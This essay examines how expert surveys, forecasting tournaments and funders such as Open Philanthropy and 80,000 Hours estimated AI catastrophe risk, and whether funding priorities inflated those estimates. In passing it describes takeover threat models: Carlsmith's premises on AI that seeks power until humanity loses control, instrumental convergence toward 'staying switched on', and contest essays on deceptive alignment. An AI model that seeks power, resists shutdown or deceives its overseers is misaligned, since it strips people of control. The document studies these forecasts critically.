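The other two leading concerns were large-scale disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality, neither of which was among the five most severe risks. False information and competition between developers were among the most severe risks but were not leading concerns. Overreliance on AI came 8th for concern and 20th for severity.

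So concern follows severity loosely. If worrying about a risk strongly inflated people's estimates of it, the two lists should match more closely. This is only mild evidence against a large effect, because different people produced the two lists. Everyone named their concerns, but only those who claimed expertise in a risk estimated its probability.

The experts' comments suggest another reason for the mismatch. One weighed likelihood against the scale of harm. Another left out risks that governance and technical safeguards would probably reduce, and chose ones that would be hard to prevent. A third picked the loss of human agency partly because it would be "highly neglected". Without being told to, these experts were applying parts of the three-factor framework. Their top concerns therefore mix probability with stakes, neglectedness and tractability, and don't show how likely they thought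 each risk was.

The repeated rounds could provide some evidence about deference, since experts saw charts of the group's answers along with other people's reasons. After reading the others' reasons, one expert changed a rating of schools' vulnerability to failures among interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" and gave several arguments for the change. This looks like learning, but someone who was just following the group could also give arguments. A future study could separate learning from deference by showing half of the experts only the chart and the other half only the reasons.

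The researchers point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general, and may be most worried about their own specialities. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form open to anyone with the right background.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

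In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave specialists and skilled forecasters months to change one another's minds. The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the spread behind these medians in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, a quarter said 1% or more, and the lowest quarter of forecasts were too close to zero to see on the article's chart.

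Forecasters can't be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. They also paid people for persuading others, but they reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

The forecasters' reluctance to change their figures counts against several explanations of the gap. If the experts' figures were high only because they had spent too long among worried colleagues, months of argument with sceptics should have lowered them a little. If the superforecasters' figures were low only because they didn't know the arguments, meeting the experts should have raised them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts mostly reflect the beliefs people held when they entered the field. If so, the gap results more from selection than from feedback. But several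 years in a profession might also change someone's beliefs, and a few months of debate can't reverse or reveal that change.

The institute then ran a smaller study of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point.

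The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could cause severe harm and how quickly the world changes. It's hard to see how a difference in values could produce that pattern, since someone who inflated probabilities because the outcome is terrible should do so over a thousand years too.

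In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts against events. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025 and the experts 8.6%. On four tests of AI ability, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

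Specialist knowledge therefore seems to have helped experts forecast at least the pace of progress, which is evidence against explaining their higher risk estimates purely as bias. This doesn't show that the 3% estimate is right, because the check found no clear relationship between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk. Someone could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of the systems.

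The tournament and Delphi estimates of AI risk are not directly comparable, because the two studies defined catastrophe differently and surveyed different people at different times. Tournament forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, while the Delphi experts gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, at least sixty times as high. But a tournament catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, whereas a Delphi catastrophe could be a $100 billion loss. The gap is therefore not evidence that experts became much more worried in the three years between the studies.

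### How wording changes the answers

Small changes in a question's wording can double the estimate. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One group gave a median of 5% for the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that this will happen because humans cannot control advanced AI systems.

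The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The wording probably gave people a particular story to imagine, and a story is easier to believe than a bare outcome. Adding a few words raised the estimate by as much as Joe Carlsmith's published credence rose.

The same survey produced an even larger gap in forecasts of progress. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. Using such surveys to detect feedback therefore requires repeating the old question word for word, even if it was a bad one.

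Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI professionals an open question about what one thing about AI worried them most, and 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, and 9% named misinformation. This does not contradict a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because the 3% is a share of people rather than a probability, a difference that headlines obscure. A researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of disaster and still worry most about misinformation, which she sees every day.

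Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts looked at why they disagree about AI risk. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

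Field's result could arise because learning about AI safety makes people worried, because worried people read more about safety, or because people pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from the same colleagues. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, however many people answer it.

Newer panels partly fix this by surveying the same people more than once. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys several hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the questions are about AI's progress and effects, and many of the questions will have answers within a few years. If such a panel also recorded when members changed jobs or took grants for safety work, it could show whether their estimates of risk changed before or after they did so.

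### Whether the numbers are fit for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use estimates of existential risk from AI. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, so a probability is no use to it without a justification that a sceptic could accept. They see only three possible sources for that justification.

One way to estimate a risk is from past cases, as an insurer does when it uses the accidents of similar drivers. Human extinction from AI has no similar cases, and animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal little about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system. Another way is to use theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but astronomers can work out how often large impacts should happen from physics and records of thousands of small ones. No comparable theory describes AI development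 or how people will govern it. That leaves personal judgement, which a sceptic might accept from someone with an excellent record of forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record would prove nothing here, and they have a neat calculation to show it. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never says less than 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and the cost of the error is small even then. With the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, the average difference between them is of the order of

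0.01² = 0.0001

The scores have a variance of about 0.1, so the random error in an average over N events is about √(0.1/N). For that error to be well below 0.0001, N has to be around 100 million. With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, N has to be around a trillion. A forecaster could therefore overstate every remote danger for a whole career without damaging their record.

The calculation is right for forecasters who answer a broad mixture of questions, few of which concern unlikely events. A tester who asked only about unlikely events would learn much faster. If a forecaster gives 200 independent events a 3% chance each, about six should happen if the forecaster is right, but fewer than one if the true chance is 0.38%. So a few hundred well-chosen questions could expose a habit of overestimating by as much as the gap between the tournament's two groups. They could not show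 that the habit carries over to forecasts of extinction from AI, where the complaint about the lack of similar cases still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates that are too high. People go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and then work with others who believe the same. Within AI safety, they write, stating a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. Forecasting also attracts people from effective altruism who were already worried. These are charges of self-selection and feedback, but the essay offers them as suspicions, and its finding that few people change their minds is as much evidence against feedback as for it.

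Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons concerns uncertainty. A forecaster who thinks the right figure could be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, with equal confidence in each, has a middle guess of 0.1%. The average is about 3.4%, and a scoring rule that rewards honesty will lead her to report it. They think the middle figure may be closer to what we mean by her belief. But the average is the correct number for a funder to multiply by the stakes, because it is the chance of disaster after allowing for her doubts. It would still help if she published all three figures, because readers can't tell from 3.4% alone that two of her guesses were 0.1% or less.

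They set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that those who want to restrict AI must bear the burden of proof. This position is defensible but not neutral, because it treats needless restriction as the worse mistake. Rudner thought nobody could avoid this sort of judgement when deciding how much evidence is enough. A government more afraid of missing a real danger would put the burden on those who oppose restriction.

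In a related objection, a reader asked in the comments how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk if the forecasts are so unreliable. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but the reader wanted policies that also help if it is high.

Another reader asked what experts assume about human efforts to prevent a disaster when they estimate its probability. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity is low partly because people would try to deflect it, so the low probability doesn't justify closing the observatories that look for asteroids. Doing nothing is harder to define for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. The Delphi study tries to address this problem with two scenarios. But the researchers kept the description of "pragmatic"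 efforts short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

The essay also gives evidence of how policymakers interpret forecasts. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her outlook techno-optimistic because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a probability about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

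The essay argues well against treating a survey average as a measurement, but less well against asking for probabilities at all. A funder who refuses to state a probability still has to decide how much to spend, and will act on some belief about the risk that nobody else can see. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to public policy and accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. They also praise the tournament for publishing forecasters' reasons, which most importance scores don't include.

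### Separating feedback from selection and expertise

If safety researchers give higher estimates of AI risk than other AI researchers do, the cause could be recruitment, learning or feedback, and a single survey would give the same result in all three cases. Surveying people before they join the field and again some years later would show how much of the gap was there from the start. A better design would compare applicants whom a safety fellowship narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Both groups wanted to do the work, so they should start out about equally worried. Choosing among the borderline applicants by lottery would make the comparison cleaner. If the accepted group's estimates then rose more than the rejected group's, joining the field must have caused the difference.

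Fellows also read more about AI than the applicants the fellowship rejected, so telling learning from feedback requires another comparison. The organisers could pay some of the rejected applicants to study the same material for the same number of hours, without the job or the colleagues. If their estimates rose as much as the fellows' did, the material would be the likely cause. If only the fellows' estimates rose, that would point to feedback, particularly if the fellows were no better than the others at predicting what AI systems would do next. Even then, the comparison would not fully separate the two, because fellows learn some things only by doing research.

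Judging by the spread of the AI experts' answers in the tournament, the study would need about 270 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the typical estimate. Also asking everyone beforehand would reduce that number, because people's later answers tend to resemble their earlier ones. If the correlation between the two were 0.9, about 50 people in each group would be enough.

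## What AI safety funders and career advisers wrote from 2016 to 2026

Until someone runs a study like that, the nearest substitute is what funders and advisers wrote at the time. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and 80,000 Hours both made AI a leading priority in 2016 and have kept publishing their reasons. If making AI a priority inflated their estimates of the risk, those estimates should have risen after 2016 by more than the evidence warranted. If the beliefs came first, people there should have become convinced of the risk before the organizations committed money or staff.

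### Open Philanthropy's case in 2016

Open Philanthropy began looking into AI before it had a firm view of the danger. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a page on an early and deliberately brief investigation, staff wrote that they thought the topic worth a look because the stakes were high and few philanthropists were paying attention. They described much about the risk as highly uncertain, including when AI might match people at most jobs. Choosing what to investigate by its stakes does no harm, because an investigation can lead to a low estimate of the risk as easily as a high one.

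One argument on that page is harder to defend. Many prominent researchers had signed a 2015 open letter on AI research priorities, and Open Philanthropy didn't know whether they meant to endorse work on losing control of advanced AI. It counted their endorsement as a reason to take the problem more seriously, but it also counted a lack of engagement as a reason for concern, because people well placed to examine the question might be failing to do so. If both answers were evidence of danger, staff should have raised their estimate of the risk without waiting to find out which was true. Experts' lack of engagement is better understood as a sign of neglectedness, since one more person does more good where nobody else is examining the question. Open Philanthropy did not separate that point from how likely the danger was.

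In his 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky announced that AI would become a major priority and assessed it on the three factors. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more with "moderate robustness", and at 1% or more with "high robustness". He gave no number for the chance of a globally catastrophic accident. His rough impression was that it did not have "a high overall likelihood", given that people would try to prevent it, but that it might still be likely enough to matter a great deal because of the stakes. He had heard very different opinions about the size of this risk and could imagine changing his own within a year or so.

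The importance of accidents in that 20-year window is a product of three things:

importance = chance of transformative AI × chance of a catastrophic accident if it arrives × stakes

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more, described the chance of an accident only as "not high", and gave no figure for the stakes. He called AI something of an outlier in importance because he thought the stakes more than made up for a discount such as a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years". Using the 10% figure, the combined probability is 0.1% if "not high" means 1%, and 2% if it means 20%. His wording allows both readings, which would be 2.6 points apart on the 80,000 Hours scoring table. He also counted the misuse of AI by dictators or terrorists towards its importance, again without a number.

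The forecast of transformative AI also affected tractability. Karnofsky had long considered tractability the weakest part of the case, because the technology might change so much before it became dangerous that present research would be useless. He became more hopeful partly because he now thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, when existing methods could still be relevant. That is reasonable, but it means one forecast raised two of the three factors. A critic who thinks the forecast of 10% is too high, and who is scoring the risk from AI at any date, should lower both.

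One of Karnofsky's reservations is close to the charge of feedback. He saw a risk that an "echo chamber" was distorting Open Philanthropy's thinking, with its closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing its view of AI's importance. He did not consider this concern fatal. Staff had asked to talk with 35 AI and machine-learning researchers they had no strong ties to, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and had held 25 of these conversations by the time he wrote. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected and became slightly more positive about the cause.

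This was a sensible check, though a few well-known researchers whom staff suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. "A couple" of the 25 who talked were highly sceptical, or about 8%. If all ten missing researchers were too, the share would be about 34%. Most of those who talked had spent little time on the question, so their general support was weak evidence about the size of the risk. They were also giving a foundation their opinion of its own plans, and a researcher can welcome money for safety work without thinking a catastrophe likely.

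### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky's beliefs had already changed a lot by then. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes how they changed from 2007 to 2016. At first he found the idea of dangerous AI fascinating, but he thought the most important fact about it was that relevant experts didn't support it. He assumed they had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to make. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had been warning about AI for years. His best guess at the missing counterargument was that future AI would work as a "tool" that people consult, so nobody would need to build an "agent" that pursues goals.

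Before Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky skimmed it and thought it similar to what MIRI had been saying. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, agreed that giving AI the right values was a problem. The critics who did respond had no arguments that Karnofsky found compelling, and none of the AI researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 persuaded him that there were no strong unstated counterarguments. He was also learning about machine learning, where current methods seemed to make agents easier to build, and their workings harder to inspect, than he had assumed.

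By early 2015 he thought the danger was real, and the decision to make AI a major priority came in 2016. Records from the time support parts of this account, which otherwise relies on his memory. The 2012 critique is public, and in June 2014 he wrote that he hoped to make AI a priority if the lack of activity turned out to be unjustified. So his main change of belief came before the decision. The order is less clear for his view of how soon transformative AI might arrive, because that view changed during 2015, when Open Philanthropy was already helping to fund research on AI risk.

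Karnofsky also came to trust the people making the argument. In 2007 he had thought the community that later became effective altruism was interesting but had accomplished little and was too ready to accept extraordinary claims. By 2016 he saw it as Open Philanthropy's natural peer group, and he wrote that this made him more inclined to believe it had thought through its arguments about AI carefully. Yet one of the biggest reasons for his new trust was the community's interest in AI, which he had once seen as a strange obsession and now saw as an early insight.

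That makes it possible to count the same evidence twice. Suppose someone starts with a 10% credence in a danger, and a book's reception leads her to triple the odds, raising her credence to 25%. The book's success also makes the people who warned of the danger look wise. If she then doubles the odds because people that wise believe in the danger, she reaches 40%, but the extra 15 points come from evidence she has already used. The second step would be legitimate if she had other grounds for trusting them, as Karnofsky did. He had been impressed by the breadth and critical habits of particular researchers, and he had found that key people in the community argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%, whereas many MIRI supporters he met earlier had argued that even an infinitesimal chance would be enough.

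Ranking causes also made Karnofsky readier to believe the community's claims about AI. Between 2013 and 2015, Open Philanthropy assessed many problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and found that most of the causes that excited the community, such as farm animal welfare and biosecurity, did very well. Karnofsky concluded that the community's excitement was a better guide to what he would find promising than he had thought, which increased his trust in it. This is the closest thing in his account to feedback from rankings to beliefs about risk. The inference is shaky, because agreement about farm animals may show only that two groups give chickens a similar moral weight, which has no bearing on whether AI systems will be hard to control.

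Karnofsky considered social influence too. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then joined Open Philanthropy. He called his changing social circle a real but "relatively minor" factor, though few people can judge such influence on themselves accurately. The Open Philanthropy document's account of how his standards of evidence changed is more useful. He became less likely to treat a lack of expert endorsement as a sign that an argument was wrong, and more likely to give weight to arguments that the effective altruism community took seriously. Such changes would affect later credences as well as the one that prompted them, and he acknowledged that his changes of mind had partly driven one another.

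### Carlsmith's six premises

By 2021 an Open Philanthropy researcher had put a number on much of what Karnofsky had described in words. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six premises, each conditional on those before it:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand how gaining power would affect them and the world.
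2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion worth.
5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

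*AI Probability Trees*, a later summary, gives Carlsmith's probabilities for the first four premises as 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%. Their product is 13.5%, so the last two must multiply to about 37% to give the total of 5%. A critic who doubts one premise can replace its probability and recalculate. Most of the moral judgement is in premise 6, which someone could reject if they thought a world run by AI systems might be good. Carlsmith did not assume that humans should always keep power. Carlsmith's report also left out what anyone could do about the risk and how that work would compare with work on other problems, so the 5% estimate does not include tractability.

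In May 2022 Carlsmith added notes to the abstract and introduction that raised the total to more than 10%, without specifying which premises had changed. Modest shifts would have been enough. Raising the first four probabilities to 77%, 95%, 48% and 77% doubles the total, and someone could make all four changes without feeling that they had changed their mind.

A change of method could also raise the total. Breaking a risk into steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to produce low estimates, and people who notice this may adjust upwards. Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, objects that although the method may be biased, the catastrophe may really require several things to go wrong, in which case the low estimate is right. Sempere felt uneasy about correcting for the bias without giving some weight to the other possibility, and about social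 pressure among the people who discuss these estimates. This is one forecaster's impression, but Sempere belongs to the group whose figures are in question.

Carlsmith's estimate was never Open Philanthropy's official one. The post that released it, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, describes it as part of the funder's "Worldview Investigations" project but says that the views are personal. Others still relied on it. Beckstead, who by then ran grants at another foundation, thought Carlsmith's probabilities reasonable and the total perhaps somewhat low. 80,000 Hours thanked Carlsmith, among others, for comments or conversations on its 2022 profile of AI risk. Similar figures from Carlsmith, Beckstead and 80,000 Hours are therefore not independent estimates.

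### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its probability estimates about AI. Beckstead announced the contest and gave his own estimates as the ones entrants should try to change, describing them as betting odds he would consider fair. In the contest, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI able to transform the economy about as much as cheap substitutes for all human workers would.

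| Claim | Beckstead's credence | $500,000 for lowering it to | $500,000 for raising it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AGI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

Beckstead's 15% is conditional on AGI arriving. His description of how his probability was spread over the century implies about a 42% chance of AGI by 2070, so his overall probability of AGI by that date followed by catastrophe was about 6%. Most of the difference between his 15% and Carlsmith's 5% comes from what each figure assumes, so comparing them directly would make Beckstead seem three times as worried.

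The terms slightly favoured sceptics. Lowering the credence from 15% to 7% meant cutting the odds by a factor of 2.3, while raising it to 35% meant increasing them by a factor of 3.1. The $1.5 million prize required moving the credence below 3%, a change in the odds by a factor of 5.7, or above 75%, a factor of 17. Beckstead admitted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would accept that this had been a mistake. A panel of superforecasters would therefore review some entries and could recommend smaller prizes for work that the Future Fund had wrongly passed over.

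The contest never produced a result. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the deadline, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a successor with $225,000 in prizes. A panel of its employees judged the essays, giving two-thirds of the marks for changing a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying concepts. Before the contest, the panellists' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Their estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. The tenfold range in estimates of catastrophe, seven years after Open Philanthropy had made AI a major priority, suggests that working there had not pushed everyone towards one official figure, although the organisers may have chosen panellists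 who disagreed.

Most winners of Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest criticized the case for alarm. Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that there were 135 entries. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and other winning titles included *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* and *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Open Philanthropy also awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters had thought extinction from AI very unlikely, and called the results the best recent challenge to its worldview. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but it later recommended $6.3 million for the institute's other research.

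Paying for opposing arguments is a good way to correct a one-sided search, even if $300,000 was less than 0.2% of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety the next year. But Schukraft did not say in the announcement whether any judge's credence changed. The judges endorsed only some of the winning arguments, and sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Open Philanthropy had recorded the judges' credences beforehand and asked them to consider how far each essay changed them. Publishing their updated credences with the winners would have shown whether a funder with a settled priority could still be persuaded to lower its estimate of the risk.

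### Separate budgets for separate moral outlooks

Open Philanthropy also partly separates values from beliefs through worldview diversification, which Karnofsky described in his 2016 essay of that name. Under this approach, a funder divides its money between several outlooks it finds plausible and spends each share on the causes that are best under the corresponding outlook, rather than choosing one set of moral weights and giving everything to the cause that then scores highest.

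Suppose a foundation splits $100 million equally between an outlook that values only people alive now and one that also values future generations. The figures used earlier to compare AI with extreme poverty imply that the first half should go to AI once the credence in extinction reaches 12.5%, and the second half once it reaches 1%. AI therefore gets the whole $100 million at a credence of 20%, $50 million at 2%, and nothing at 0.1%. An outsider who knew the split and the moral weights, and saw AI receive exactly half, could infer that the foundation's credence was between 1% and 12.5%. The outsider could infer much less from a single undivided budget, because a funder can always explain a large grant by large stakes.

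The separation is only partial because people's outlooks include factual beliefs as well as values. People who favour work on the long-term future often believe they can predict and influence it, while people who favour global health often doubt this. A budget labelled "longtermist" therefore reflects some of these beliefs too. The boundary between longtermist and other budgets also becomes less useful as estimates of the risk from AI rise, since someone who puts that risk at 20% has reason to fund AI safety even with no interest in future generations.

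Separate teams could still help to detect feedback. The 2023 contest panel included staff from both the Global Health and Wellbeing team and the Longtermism team. If the longtermists gave much higher estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe than colleagues with access to the same research, that would suggest that their work had influenced their beliefs, or that the team had hired people who were already worried. Open Philanthropy published only the range for the whole panel, so outsiders can't compare the two teams.

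### 80,000 Hours and a field that grew tenfold

80,000 Hours also chose AI in 2016, when, according to Todd, a neural network had mastered the board game Go much faster than expected. In 2017 the organisation put the risk of a severe, even existential, catastrophe from AI within 100 years at 1% to 10%. In its 2022 profile of the risk, the main author, Benjamin Hilton, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at around 10%, adding that some experts thought it was as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%. His figure was an overall guess based on other people's estimates. The profile gave it under the heading of scale, beside the judgement that AI was a bigger threat to humanity's long-term prospects than any other known issue, so readers could see the probability estimate that went into the importance rating.

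In 2022, Hilton estimated that about 300 people were working directly on the problem. By 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* put the number at "a few thousand". If that means 3,000, one extra person now increases the workforce by 0.03% instead of 0.3%, so neglectedness has fallen tenfold, or two points on the scoring table. With everything else unchanged, a new recruit does a tenth as much good. The size of the fall is uncertain. Hilton's 90% interval of 100 to 1,500 people allows for anything from a twofold to a thirtyfold fall, and his strict definition left out people still in training. Spending has grown at least as fast. Hilton estimated that all spending on the worst risks in 2020 was about $50 million, and Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit twenty times as much in a year.

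AI nevertheless stayed at the top of the list. A higher credence in catastrophe can't easily explain why. Importance is proportional to that credence, which can rise at most tenfold from 10%, so 80,000 Hours would have had to become certain of catastrophe just to offset the growth in the workforce.

The size of AI's lead explains more. When 80,000 Hours compared AI with factory farming, it estimated that AI's scale was 100 to 1,000 times larger, and AI would still be well ahead if it became ten times less neglected. 80,000 Hours considers pandemics only somewhat less pressing than AI, so a loss of neglectedness that large could have reversed their order. But Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose at least fivefold between 2024 and 2026, while its AI safety commitments were on course to rise about sixfold, so the two fields' relative neglectedness may have changed little in those two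 years.

Tractability may also have improved. In 2022 Hilton described the research as very young and listed a shortage of experienced people to train newcomers among the field's bottlenecks. There are now many more senior researchers and far more capable systems to study. Todd points to many concrete projects that seem likely to help at least a bit, although he says progress on AI risk is much harder to measure than in global health. If doubling the workforce achieves more than it used to, that offsets part of the decline in neglectedness.

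The 2026 article argues that the field is still neglected by comparing it with other causes, and notes that one conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. This comparison supports the claim that AI gets less attention than climate change, but it doesn't show how much the case for one more AI safety researcher has weakened since 2022. Given that weakening, Todd does ask whether stranger problems might now deserve the place that AI safety had in 2015. He suggests the moral status of digital minds and the gradual loss of human influence in an economy run by AI. He estimates that only tens of people focus directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power.

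In one respect, the newer article gives readers less to check. It says that many credible people think the risks are lower than 80,000 Hours does, but its main text quotes surveys of researchers and forecasters instead of giving an overall figure to replace Hilton's 10%. Todd, writing in a personal capacity, says only that 5% is too low. The article does mention 10%, but as an example of a small chance of rapid transformation that would still be worth preparing for. Someone who remembers the 2022 profile could easily mistake that threshold for Hilton's estimate.

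### Coefficient Giving's spending

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

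The head of this grantmaking gives two main reasons for the speed. The first is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, a view based on rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue of leading AI companies, and personal daily use of AI. The second is that new donors may soon bring much more money, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well. Neither reason is a claim that catastrophe has become more likely if transformative AI arrives, and the page gives no probability of catastrophe.

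So the spending is weak evidence of anyone's credence. Under a simple model in which the right budget is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, a sixfold increase would mean that a credence of 10% had risen to 60%, but nobody at Coefficient Giving has to believe that to support the increase. The funder is also giving more to global health and farm animal welfare, which forecasts about AI catastrophe would not explain. More money and better proposals could account for much of the growth in AI grants, and an earlier deadline could justify spending the same total sooner.

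Coefficient Giving now makes grants quickly, which leaves fewer occasions for a colleague to ask whether the danger from AI is as large as everyone assumes. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and the funder approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. This speed makes sense if AI is advancing quickly. Coefficient Giving also pays for some of the evidence it may rely on. It has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. This is less of a concern than paying for a judgement about whether people will lose control of AI, because outsiders can check Epoch's published data.

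### Whether AI progress explains the changes

People who don't award grants have shortened their AI timelines too, as the funders have. Todd reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put AGI 50 years away in 2020 and later fell to five years. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than it had been a year before. Some Metaculus forecasters move in the same circles as the funders, but most of the thousands of surveyed researchers probably do not, and a foundation's priorities could hardly have changed all their forecasts. Since both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, shorter timelines look like a reasonable response to events.

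For the probability of catastrophe, the record is much thinner:

| Year | Source | Credence | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky | At least 10% | Transformative AI within 20 years |
| 2017 | 80,000 Hours | 1% to 10% | Severe, even existential, catastrophe from AI within 100 years |
| 2021 | Carlsmith | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| 2022 | Carlsmith | More than 10% | The same |
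| 2022 | Hilton | About 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years |
| 2022 | Beckstead | 15% | Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy's panel | About 5% to 50% | The same as Beckstead |

Only Carlsmith's figures show one person answering the same question twice. The column as a whole doesn't show a trend, because Karnofsky's 10% is not a probability of catastrophe and the last two rows assume that AGI has arrived. 80,000 Hours came close to repeating a question, and its 2022 answer was at the top of its 2017 range. The rise may be larger than those figures suggest, because the 2017 range also covered severe catastrophes that were not existential, but five years of AI progress could explain the rise. None of these estimates of catastrophe dates from before 2016, when Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours made AI a priority,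 so they can't show whether credences rose afterwards.

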